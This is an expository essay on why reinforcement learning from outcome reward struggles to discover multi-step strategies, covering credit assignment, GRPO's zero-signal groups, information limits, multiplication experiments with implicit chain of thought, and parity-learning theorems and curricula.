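# Why learning a strategy from outcome reward is harder than running it once found

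## What outcome reward tells a learner and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and then scoring what it did. In the version now common for language models, the model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, and a program checks the final result. The training algorithm then makes attempts like those that passed more likely and those like the failures less likely. The score is usually 1 or 0 and covers the whole attempt, however long it is.

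This has worked very well, but a score for the final result helps only a learner that sometimes gets that result right. On a task with many dependent steps, a learner may fail every time, even though its network could carry out all the steps if its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were set correctly. A network's failure to learn a task is therefore weak evidence that it is incapable of the task. It may still gain the ability in another way, such as through *transfer*, which means succeeding at an untrained task because of training on other tasks.

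### A six-step example

In a task with six steps and five options at each step, where exactly one sequence of choices succeeds, a learner that knows nothing has 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences to try. Trying them in order takes about 7,800 attempts on average and 15,625 at worst. If someone scores every step, the learner can try options for the first step until one scores as correct, which takes at most five tries, and then move on to the second step. The whole task then takes at most thirty tries.

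Once the learner has found the sequence, little difficulty remains. Storing it takes about 14 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the 15,625 possible sequences. A learner that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds on 0.99⁶, or 94%, of its attempts. Doubling the length to 12 steps lowers the success rate only to 89% but raises the number of possible sequences to about 244 million.

A *strategy* is a procedure of several dependent steps that solves every instance of a task. The example has only one instance, so its strategy is a fixed sequence, but in realistic tasks the right choice at each step varies with the instance. *Discovery* happens when training reaches weights that carry out the strategy, and *execution* is running the strategy with those weights. *Capacity* is what a network of a given design and size could compute with the right weights. In the example, capacity is ample and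 execution is easy, but discovery is hard because the learner finds out so little from each attempt.

An *outcome signal* is any training signal that depends only on the final result, whereas *step supervision* also shows or scores the intermediate steps. The gap between 15,625 tries and 30 comes from *credit assignment*, which means working out which steps or internal computations contributed to a good or bad outcome. Of the 15,624 wrong sequences, 24 are wrong at only one step. They get the same reward of 0 as a sequence that is wrong at all six, so the learner can't tell from the reward that it was close.

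Marvin Minsky described the credit assignment problem in 1961 with games such as chess and checkers in mind, where a single win or loss follows from a vast number of decisions. Allen Newell had already doubted that the result of a whole game held enough information for a program to learn from. Minsky proposed defining success for each subgoal and training on a graded series of problems. The second is an early form of what is now called a *curriculum*, which is training data arranged or mixed so that easier problems help the model learn harder ones.

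The count of 15,625 assumes blind guessing, and prior knowledge lowers it a great deal. A learner that chooses correctly half the time at each step succeeds on one attempt in 64, which gives it plenty to learn from. Language models usually start reinforcement learning in roughly this position, because they have already learned to predict large amounts of text. But success still becomes rarer as tasks get longer. With 20 steps and the same odds at each step, about one attempt in a million succeeds.

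### A score for an attempt, or the right answer

This counting concerns *outcome reward*, which scores a complete attempt but not its individual steps. The learner has to succeed by chance before it can learn from a success. In *final-answer supervision*, training shows the model the correct final answer to each problem but not the steps that lead to it, so the model doesn't have to find the answer by chance. Even if a network gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, training on the first example pushes it strongly toward that answer.

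The gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment to the weights) may still fail to help. Suppose a network must apply six rules in turn to a starting number and report the result, using only *latent computation*, meaning computation inside the network that isn't written out as text. Training adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. A slight change toward computing the first intermediate number correctly makes the right answer more likely only if later parts of the network already use that number properly, and early in training they don't. Memorizing the example does make the right answer more likely, and so does learning that some answers are more common than others. The gradient can therefore be large and still contain almost no information about the missing steps. Finding out how often this happens, and on which tasks, requires experiments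 because it can't be determined by counting sequences.

A network can also memorize its training problems without learning the strategy, so success on them is hard to interpret. One check is whether it can solve problems longer or deeper than any it saw in training (*length generalization*).

Learning theorists also distinguish between learning from answers and learning from steps. A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi et al., 2025) models a generator that appends one token (a word or part of a word) at a time for T steps. The last token counts as the answer and everything before it as thinking. The paper defines learnability separately for a learner that sees only the last token and one that sees the whole string. Later work in the same framework, such as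 *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), calls the first setting end-to-end supervision and the second chain-of-thought supervision. These papers are about how many examples a learner needs. That is only part of the difficulty, because gradient-based training can fail to find the right rule even when the training set contains enough examples to determine it.

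### The gradient when every attempt fails

For outcome reward, the formulas show exactly where learning stops. A language model acts as a policy π: given the text so far, sₜ, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, aₜ. A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from the model. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the weights θ so as to raise the average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

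R is the reward of a rollout, E is the average over rollouts, and each term in the sum is the direction that makes one token of the rollout more probable. The baseline b is a reference level, such as the model's usual reward on that problem. Subtracting b makes the estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the estimate's average, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. A rollout becomes more probable if its reward is above b and less probable if it is below.

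The general form of the theorem weights each token by the reward still to come after it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) covers the case where the only reward arrives at the end. The reward still to come is then R at every position, so the opening words, the decisive step and the filler all get the same credit. If a rollout succeeds because of one good step, everything around that step is reinforced too. Over many rollouts, the credit given to filler tends to average out, because filler also appears in failures. Credit assignment under outcome reward therefore depends on statistics over many attempts, some of which have to succeed.

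*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the baseline that much of this training now uses, in an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same problem and gives rollout i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

This is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and it takes the place of R − b. If one rollout in 16 succeeds, the success gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If none succeeds, every reward is 0, the mean is 0 and every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is 0 as well, which would leave 0/0, and the convention in *DRIFT* (2026) is to set the advantage to zero. Mishra and colleagues leave out the division, so in their version the zero follows directly. Either way the reward moves no weights. (The full algorithm also penalizes drift away from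 a reference model. That term survives, but it contains no information about how to solve the problem.)

A group whose rollouts all succeed also has zero advantage, though the model has less left to learn in that case. The chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the success rate of a single rollout and G is the group size. For groups of 16 and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance is 1.6%. For a blind learner on the six-step task, about one group in a thousand would be usable.

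*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with step supervision. A second model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that point on. Failed rollouts can then receive different scores, and a good first step can earn credit even when the answer is wrong. This method requires a model that can judge steps reliably.

The dead case can be common on hard problems. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026), which calls problems with no successes the dead zone, reports that ordinary GRPO reached a pass@16 of only about 35% on a set of hard mathematics problems. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, so on most of these problems all 16 attempts failed and gave the learner nothing to learn from. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems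 on which every rollout fails and the model's relative performance. The correlation is strong, but weak models fail more often for many reasons, so it does not show that the missing gradient caused the weakness.

Pass@k can be much higher than a system's success rate on a single attempt. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the attempts from across the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found that at least one attempt succeeded on 98.9% of tasks. Their own method of picking the best attempt reached 86.5%. The pool mixed many systems, so 98.9% overstates how many tasks any one of them could solve by repeated sampling.

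Learning starts slowly near the edge of the dead zone and then speeds up. Without the division by the standard deviation, the strength of the signal from a group is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), as Beliaev points out. It is about 250 times larger at a success rate of one half than at 1 in 1,000. Each success makes more successes likely, and those make the next update larger. We would therefore expect the learning curve to stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply. People often call this pattern *grokking*, a word first used for generalization that comes long after a network has memorized its training data.

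### How many bits a yes or no can hold

GRPO is one algorithm, and a cleverer one might waste less. Information theory sets a limit that applies to all of them. If attempts succeed with probability p, one yes-or-no result provides on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A success-or-failure outcome gives a learner at most 1 bit of information on average, when the success rate is 50%. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a success gives about 10 bits but is rare, while a failure gives about 0.0014 bits because it was nearly certain. The average is about 0.011 bits per attempt, so a learner needs at least 88 attempts for each bit. The first blind attempt at the six-step task gives about 0.001 bits on average, but the sequence contains 14 bits.

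Toby Ord applied this reasoning to language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Reasoning models at the time wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so a reward of at most one bit per attempt provided less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, it provides less than a millionth of a bit per token. Learning to predict text provides up to 16 bits per token at the start and, by Ord's estimate, about 3 once training is well under way. Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on the information supplied, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. A graded score could also provide more than one bit per attempt.

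An obvious objection is that reinforcement learning on language models works, and quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author labels speculative, tries to explain this. Large gains often come within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes within ten. Further training on the model's own successful attempts does worse, although it provides a signal at every token. The essay suggests that most of the bits in text prediction concern wording that doesn't affect the task, whereas the one bit from a rollout concerns whether the task succeeded.

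That seems right, and it is a good reason not to read the million-to-one ratio as a ratio of usefulness. But the argument doesn't apply to a learner that never succeeds. The essay acknowledges this limit, saying that reinforcement learning works when the required change from the starting model is small. Developers therefore add "mid-training", a stage of text prediction on material that resembles the behavior they want, so that some rollouts succeed when reinforcement learning begins.

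### Whether the signal or the network runs out

If outcome reward supplies so little information, a model should need few parameters to store what it learns from it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested this using LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. The add-on's size depends on a number called its rank. On mathematics problems with correctness of the answer as the reward, rank-1 add-ons, the smallest possible, did as well as training all eight billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the reward supplied at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 add-ons together have 3 million parameters. In supervised training, where each example supplies much more information, low-rank add-ons did run out of capacity and learning slowed.

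So the model had more capacity than it needed for anything it could learn from the reward. This finding doesn't extend to capacity in general, because the frozen model underneath did most of the computing.

A more direct test changes only how often the network succeeds. Beliaev started each rollout partway through a correct solution and kept adjusting the starting point so that about half the rollouts succeeded. The supplied part shrank to nothing toward the end of training. Only the tokens the model wrote itself affected the weights. With the same amount of compute, excluding a one-time measurement of how hard the problems were, a model with 0.6 billion parameters ended up 2.1 times as accurate as under ordinary GRPO when tested on new problems without help. A model with 1.7 billion parameters was 1.6 times as accurate.

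In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) began training with solved examples in half of the prompts and steadily reduced that share to zero. One of their tasks was programming in Q, a terse language for financial databases that is rare in public code. Before reinforcement learning, their model solved none of the test problems. After ordinary GRPO, it wrote valid Q 89% of the time but solved only 5% of the problems. With the temporary examples, it solved 26%, though it wrote valid code somewhat less often. On five puzzle tasks with two models, the gains from the examples ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, but with a different reinforcement learning algorithm the examples made results worse on two of the five.

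In both experiments, a network eventually did without help what outcome reward alone had not taught it in the training it received. The network's size was unchanged, so capacity was not the obstacle on those problems. But partial solutions and worked examples contain correct steps, so both experiments gave the network information about the strategy as well as raising its success rate. Neither result shows how much a higher success rate would have helped without that information.

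## Multiplying numbers without writing down the working

Multiplication allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can keep the network and the problems fixed and change only what they show the network during training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) did this with products of two four-digit numbers. They used a small *transformer*, the network design behind current language models, which passes a row of tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, several *attention heads* carry information from earlier positions in the row to later ones. Their transformer had two layers with four heads each and started from random weights. It had to write the product immediately after the question, so it had to do all the working as latent computation.

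Trained on only the final answers to 80,800 problems, the network got fewer than 1% of products right. The researchers then trained a network of the same design on the same problems with written working included, and removed the working a few tokens at a time until only the question and answer remained. That network got every test problem right. A larger network, with 12 layers and eight heads, did no better than the first when trained on answers alone.

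The failed network scored about 1% even on its training problems, and 60 passes through the data produced no better result than 13 passes. It had therefore failed to fit the training examples, rather than memorizing them and failing to generalize. The network got 81% of individual digits right, which leaves about one and a half wrong digits in each eight-digit product. If those errors were scattered at random, about 19% of products would still be entirely correct. Almost none were, because the errors fell on the same few digits in the middle.

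### Why the middle digits are hard

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units digits. Digit k of the product, cₖ, then comes from these steps:

sₖ = sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

rₖ = ĉₖ / 10, rounded down

Here sₖ is the sum of the partial products that belong in column k, and rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to its right (zero for the first column). Bai and colleagues use the running sum ĉₖ because it contains everything required for the rest of the calculation. Its last digit goes into the answer, and its other digits carry over to the next column.

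For 12 × 34, column 0 contains 2 × 4 = 8, so the network should write 8 and carry nothing. Column 1 contains 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so it should write 0 and carry 1. Column 2 contains 1 × 3 = 3, and adding the carry gives 4. The answer is 408.

With four-digit factors, the units digit still depends on a single partial product. Digit 3 (the thousands) depends on four partial products in its own column and on six more through the carry, and digit 5 (the hundred thousands) depends on 15 of the 16. The carries also get large, reaching 35 in 9,999 × 9,999. In principle the leftmost digit depends on all 16 partial products, but the leading digits of the factors largely determine it. The product of a number in the 8,000s and one in the 7,000s must start with 5, 6 or 7, and the factors' next digits narrow this down further.

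No such estimate works for the middle digits. If ĉ₃ is 147, the digit to write is 7, and a network that has computed only three of the four partial products can predict it hardly better than one that has computed none. This is probably why partial progress on these digits helps training so little.

### Removing the working a few tokens at a time

The training method that succeeded is *implicit chain of thought*, in which a model sees written steps during training but has to do without them afterward. Bai and colleagues took their version from Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. Deng and colleagues wrote numbers with the units digit first, so their training text for 12 × 34 begins as

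2 1 × 4 3 = 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4

The working is the part between the equals signs, which contains 48 and 360 with their digits reversed. The model first learns to write all of it. Training then drops the 8 from the start of the working, then the 4, then the plus sign, and so on until the answer directly follows the question. At each stage the model has to do only a little more of the calculation internally, and the remaining working still shows what that calculation should lead to.

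The method worked on much longer problems. With it, GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model with 117 million parameters, multiplied two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, a problem whose full working takes 246 tokens. When Deng and colleagues trained the same model on answers alone, its accuracy was 29% for two four-digit numbers, 1% for two five-digit numbers and zero for two seven-digit numbers.

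The working had to be removed gradually, however. On seven-digit products, the model failed to learn the task when 16 tokens were dropped per pass through the data instead of eight, and it did much worse when the working was removed from the end instead of the beginning. Discovery was far from certain even with step supervision. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and the other failed.

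### What the successful network does

Bai and colleagues examined how their two-layer network multiplies. In the first layer, a head at a given position reads mainly one digit from each factor and stores a representation of the two digits' product there. The researchers call this caching. When the network writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the products it needs from those positions.

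Digit 2 of the answer, for example, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus a carry determined mostly by a₁b₀ and a₀b₁. The first layer stores a₂b₀ at the position of b₀, and both a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ at the position of b₂. It stores the two products for the carry at the position of the first answer digit. The second layer then reads from all three positions. Two layers are enough because the network computes the partial products in parallel, long before it needs them.

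The network trained on answers alone lacked this structure. When the researchers changed one digit of a factor and measured the effect on each answer digit, the successful network responded as multiplication requires. In the failed network, the factors' low-order digits lacked the influence they should have had on the middle of the answer. The researchers could also estimate ĉₖ from the successful network's internal state much more accurately than from the failed network's, using a simple linear formula. This suggests that the failed network didn't compute the running sums accurately, rather than computing them and then misusing them.

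### Where training on answers stalls

The learning curves for individual digits show how training failed. When the network was trained on answers alone, the error on digits 0, 1 and 7 dropped to nearly zero almost at once, and digit 2 followed later. The error on digits 3 to 6 leveled off. By then those four digits were the only remaining source of gradient, so all further weight updates were aimed at their error but did not reduce it. The 12-layer network had the same flat curves.

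Other experiments have found the same order of difficulty. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit products. It got the units digit right every time and the leading digit 91% of the time, but the middle digits only about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers trained to multiply a 40-digit number by a single digit learned the answer from both ends inward, whatever order the digits were written in.

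The curves stayed flat because gradient descent couldn't use the information in the form it came in, not because there was too little of it. Training compares the network's output with the correct answer digit by digit, and eight digits can hold up to 27 bits, far more than a right-or-wrong score.

Bai and colleagues tested this diagnosis by adding one more training target. At each answer position, a small linear readout from two of the second-layer heads had to predict the running sum ĉₖ. The total loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, became

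L = L_answer + λ · (average of (zₖ − ĉₖ)²)

where zₖ is the readout's prediction and λ sets how much the extra term counts. The two-layer network now reached 99%. It again learned digits 0, 1 and 7 first, but then worked inward and learned digit 5 last.

The extra term is still step supervision, because ĉₖ is an intermediate result, even though the network never saw written working and the paper presents this as learning without any supervision from a chain of thought. Eight numbers per problem were enough, which is strikingly few given that the written working takes more than forty tokens.

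### Whether the network was too small

These results are evidence against a capacity explanation. Two different training methods led the two-layer design to weights that multiply correctly, so such weights exist. Training the same design on the same problems with answers alone did not produce a model that multiplies correctly, even with ten more layers.

A network can still be too small for the task. The smallest network in which Bai and colleagues got implicit chain of thought to work had two layers and four heads. Qiu and colleagues' one-layer network scored 0% on five-digit products however they changed the data. GPT-2 Small could not learn to do all the working for 11-digit products internally, which Deng and colleagues attributed to its limited capacity.

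That last diagnosis may be premature, since a similar one has already failed. In the first paper on the method, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained one network to predict the internal states of a second network that wrote out its working, and a third to answer from those predictions. GPT-2 Small reached only 10% accuracy on five-digit multiplication this way, while the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium reached 96%. The researchers suggested that the method might need enough layers for the intermediate calculations. Six months later, the simpler method of removing tokens got GPT-2 Small to 95% on the same task with the same 12 layers.

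Bai and colleagues also write that a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters "still plateaus at 95% accuracy", citing *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2023). That paper's results are more favorable to training on answers than this suggests. Its model, MathGLM-2B, got 94.9% of four-digit products right on a public test set. Only fully correct answers counted, so this figure is comparable to the 1% above, not to the 81% of individual digits. Yang and colleagues trained the model from scratch rather than fine-tuning an existing one. Accuracy rose with size, from 79.7% at 10 million parameters to 94.9% at two billion, and they report no plateau. Their training data included worked steps for long expressions, but only the product for a single multiplication of two whole numbers.

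A transformer can learn to multiply four-digit numbers from answers, and size helps, but size is not the main difference between the runs that worked and those that didn't. Deng, Prasad and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 on the answers to 808,000 four-digit problems. The small model reached 29% accuracy, the medium one 76% and the large one 34%. MathGLM's smallest version beat all three with a fraction of their parameters. It had 50 million training records covering many operations and number lengths, including a great many easy problems. The amount and mix of data probably account for most of the gap, though nobody varied them separately in that comparison.

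### Whether the difficulty lies in the layout

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that researchers have misdiagnosed the problem. On this view, distant digits affect one another only because the numbers are written in a single row and the network has a fixed number of layers to combine them. Long multiplication on paper doesn't require looking at distant digits, because each step involves only neighboring digits and a carry.

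Wei demonstrated this with binary numbers laid out on a grid, where the cell in row i and column j holds aᵢbⱼ. At each step, values move diagonally toward one column, and carries move along that column. Every update depends only on adjacent cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the update rule from numbers of two to six bits. By applying the rule repeatedly, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error in any test.

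This is good evidence that the distances are a product of the layout. It is much weaker as an objection to the comparison by Bai and colleagues, because Wei's network did not learn from answers. Wei generated intermediate states of the grid and trained the network on the correct next state, so every step was supervised. The grid also contained all the partial products from the start. The layout alone was not enough, since transformers trained on the same grid predicted single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat those steps on grids larger than those in training. Wei agrees that transformers have enough capacity for multiplication at a fixed length.

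Experiments that changed the layout but still trained on answers alone support the objection more strongly. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, put spaces between the digits in both four-digit problems and their products. Their six-layer transformer's accuracy rose from 1% to 89% in the best of three runs and reached 80% and 78% in the other two. They suggest that a space gives the network a position dedicated to working out the next digit. Without spaces, the position that predicts a digit also has to represent the previous one.

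The network used those positions to hold carries. The researchers replaced its internal state at the space before one middle digit with the state from another problem that had the same column sum but a different carry. In 84% of cases, the answer digit changed to the one that the new carry implied.

Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a network the size of GPT-2 Small on 300,000 problems with factors of one to five digits, again without any working. They padded shorter numbers with zeros, so each digit always stood in the same place, and wrote the product with its units digit first. With both changes and a wider range of lengths, the network was nearly perfect on factors of up to 12 digits. Padding seems to work partly as a curriculum, because it makes a short problem a special case of a long one, so what the network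 learns from easy problems carries over to hard ones. Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of easy problems more directly by adding problems in which all but one digit of the second factor was zero. They used a deeper network and also reversed the products.

| Experiment, trained on answers only | Change | Whole products right before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, four-digit factors | Numbers padded with zeros | 8% | 73% |
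| Shen and colleagues, four-digit factors | Product also reversed | 73% | 100% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, four-digit factors | Spaces between digits | 1% | 89% |
| Qiu and colleagues, five-digit factors | More easy problems | 8.7% | 99.9% |

The layout objection is therefore partly right. Models can learn multiplication from answers, and the 1% that Bai and colleagues report applies only to one combination of format, data and training method. Mixing easy problems with hard ones can provide much of the benefit of written steps, and researchers have also tried this in reinforcement learning on multiplication.

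Limited capacity still doesn't explain the failures of the network that Bai and colleagues trained, because its layout was the same in the successful and failed runs. The experiment with spaces is less clear on this point, because extra positions give a network more room to compute as well as making it easier to train. Satariyan and colleagues also ran the version without spaces only once. Their products started with the highest digit, so the network had to deal with the carries before it could write anything.

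A good layout cannot always replace the steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied parity, the task of telling whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions in a string of bits is even or odd. An earlier theorem implies that if the strings are random and the gradients slightly inexact, training on answers alone does essentially no better than guessing unless the number of examples or updates grows faster than any fixed power of the string's length. Huang and colleagues proved that implicit chain of thought avoids this barrier. Their version removes the working in log₂ k stages, where k is the number of hidden positions, and the finished network answers in a single pass. The proof covers a simplified transformer whose attention the researchers restricted to match the levels of the calculation, so part of the strategy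 was built into the design.

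## Parity and modular addition, where learning stays flat and then jumps

Parity is the task of telling whether the bits at certain hidden positions in a string contain an odd or an even number of ones. It is easier to carry out than multiplication but can be far harder to discover. The learner sees random strings with their labels and has to predict the labels of new ones. Anyone who knows the positions can do this by reading those bits in turn and tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, so the learner only has to find the positions.

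Suppose the hidden positions are 3, 8 and 21, and the learner guesses 3, 8 and 30. The guess gives the right label only when bits 21 and 30 are equal, which happens in half of all strings, so a guess with two of the three positions right does no better than a coin flip. Guessing only 3 and 8 does no better either, because that guess is right only when bit 21 is 0. Every other wrong subset is also right exactly half the time. Its label is wrong when the positions that belong to only one of the two subsets, the guessed one or the hidden one, contain an odd number of ones, and this is true of half of all strings.

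In the six-step example, a near miss and a complete failure both got a reward of 0. Parity has the same problem even under final-answer supervision, where the learner is given the correct label for every string. The learner's accuracy doesn't show when it has found all but one of the relevant positions.

### How little the gradient contains

The mathematics is simpler if we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. The parity of a subset S is then the product of its bits, χ_S(x), which is +1 for even and −1 for odd. For two different subsets S and T, the average of χ_S(x)·χ_T(x) over all strings is 0, so their parities are uncorrelated.

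With 50 bits and a hidden subset of six, there are 15,890,700 candidates. Suppose a network with output f(x) trains on half the squared error, ½(f(x) − χ_S(x))². Averaged over all strings, the gradient for a single weight w is

E[f · g] − E[χ_S · g], where g = ∂f/∂w

Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. It measures how strongly g, the effect of the weight on the output, correlates with the correct parity. Because the candidate parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of g's correlations with them add up to at most E[g²]. Their average is therefore at most E[g²] divided by 15,890,700, the number of candidates. The square root of that bound is about 1/4,000 of the size of g, so the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically no larger than that.

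In practice, a training algorithm estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and the random error in that estimate shrinks with the square root of the batch size. For one weight, reducing the error to the size of the signal would take a batch of about 16 million strings, or roughly one per candidate.

The labels contain plenty of information. Identifying one of 15,890,700 subsets takes about 24 bits, and each label supplies up to one bit. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, recovers the subset from little more than 50 labeled strings, because each string gives one equation about which positions count. But averaging the gradient over many strings removes almost all of this information.

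### Training transformers with and without the steps

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, measured how long a transformer takes to learn parity. Their network was the size of BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, and the hidden subset always contained half the bits. They trained one version on labels alone and a second with intermediate parities added, first of pairs of hidden positions, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the whole subset. For 32 bits, with 16 hidden positions, that makes 15 parities, and the last is the answer. At test time, the second version had to write the intermediate parities itself.

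| Bits in the string | Candidate subsets | Training steps, labels only | Training steps, with intermediate parities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 185 | 79 |
| 16 | 12,870 | 212,000 | 333 |
| 18 | 48,620 | 1.5 million | not tested |
| 32 | 601 million | not learned in over 2 million | 1,480 |
| 128 | about 10³⁷ | not learned in 100,000 | 58,000 |

The counts show when accuracy on held-out strings passed 60%. The exact threshold matters little, because once accuracy began to rise, it soon went from chance to above 95%.

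Given the results on smaller tasks, the failure at 32 bits is expected. Between 12 and 18 bits, every two extra bits multiplied the training time by about seven. If that continued, 32 bits would take over a trillion steps, so failure after two million steps doesn't show that the network would never learn the task. Two million steps are still enough to show how much the intermediate parities shorten training. With them, the network first has to find a relevant pair of bits among 496 possible pairs, and each later parity depends on only two earlier values.

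The network probably did not fail for lack of capacity, since it had 12 layers and the tree of intermediate parities for 16 positions has only four levels. But writing the intermediate parities also lets a network make several passes over the problem instead of one, so the two versions of this experiment differed in execution as well as in training.

Kim and Suzuki (2024) removed that difference in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. They used 64-bit strings with 32 hidden positions and a one-layer transformer that ran on its own output 31 times, once for each parity in the tree. When the loss scored only the final answer, it stayed at the level of a network that outputs zero for every string, and using several layers instead of repeated passes did not help. The one-layer transformer solved the task when the loss also covered the intermediate parities and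 training supplied the correct earlier values at every step. It had a fixed function for combining two bits into their parity, so it only had to learn which bits to combine, but it failed to learn this from final answers alone.

But step supervision alone was not enough in their experiments. In a third version, the loss covered the intermediate parities, but the network had to build on its own earlier outputs during training. It got better at the lower levels of the tree, but errors accumulated at the higher levels, and accuracy on the final answer never rose above chance.

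### What the negative theorems cover

Wies and colleagues also proved a limit on learning of the kind that implicit chain of thought avoids. When the hidden subset contains d/2 of a string's d bits, a network trained on labels alone almost certainly ends up no better than chance unless the number of updates grows faster than any fixed power of d. The proof follows the argument about uncorrelated parities and applies to any network whose gradients don't become extremely large.

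The theorem has several important limits:

- It assumes that each update uses the gradient averaged over all possible strings, plus a tiny error. Almost everyone trains with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch. Wies and colleagues point out that their result doesn't cover SGD, and that Abbe and Sandon had already shown SGD learning parities efficiently with a specially constructed network and starting weights.
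- As Kim and Suzuki note, the proof works only for certain errors that an adversary chooses to hide the signal. It doesn't show that ordinary rounding errors would have the same effect.
- The hidden subset has to grow with the string. For a subset of fixed size k in a string of n bits, the number of candidates grows only in proportion to nᵏ.

Kim and Suzuki extended the result to finite training sets. Their guarantee is much weaker for training sets of realistic size, because wrong subsets correlate slightly with the right one by chance. They also exclude methods that compare training examples with one another, such as Gaussian elimination.

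*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moves from parity to simpler functions. A single attention head must find a hidden subset of bits when the label is the AND of those bits (1 only if all of them are 1) or the OR. The head can easily represent these functions, but the paper proves that learning them from labels alone is intractable. It also proves that one gradient update is enough if the training targets include the ANDs of pairs of hidden bits.

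The positive half of this result is good evidence that one attention head has enough capacity to pick out the subset. The negative half is weaker evidence about credit assignment than the theorems on parity, where learning by gradient fails even though every label is informative. The AND of 16 random bits is 1 for only one string in 65,536, so nearly every label is 0 and contains almost no information. A few strings labeled 1 would identify the subset, because any position with a 0 in such a string can't belong to it, so the difficulty can last only while those strings are missing from the data.

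### Easy strings that restore partial credit

A nearly correct guess scores no better than chance only because ones and zeros are equally common. If ones are rare, most strings contain few of them, and the label of a string with a single 1 shows whether that position is in the subset. The table shows how often a guess of six positions gives the right label, depending on how many of the six are correct.

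| Correct positions out of six | Ordinary random strings | Strings in which 5% of bits are ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 72% |
| 3 | 50% | 77% |
| 4 | 50% | 83% |
| 5 | 50% | 91% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

On the sparse strings, every correct position raises the score, so a learner can reach the answer by improving its guess a little at a time.

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, turned this into a two-stage curriculum. They trained a small network on sparse strings until it had learned them, then switched to ordinary random strings. The second stage is necessary because sparse training data contains hardly any strings that are half ones, and a network trained only on that data makes many errors on them. With 100 bits and 20 hidden positions, the network learned the task in 16,000 training passes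 when ones made up a fortieth of the bits in the first stage. Without the curriculum, the same network was still at chance after 25,000. Cornacchia and Mossel also proved that a two-stage curriculum can keep the total computation below a fixed power of the string's length, however many positions are hidden.

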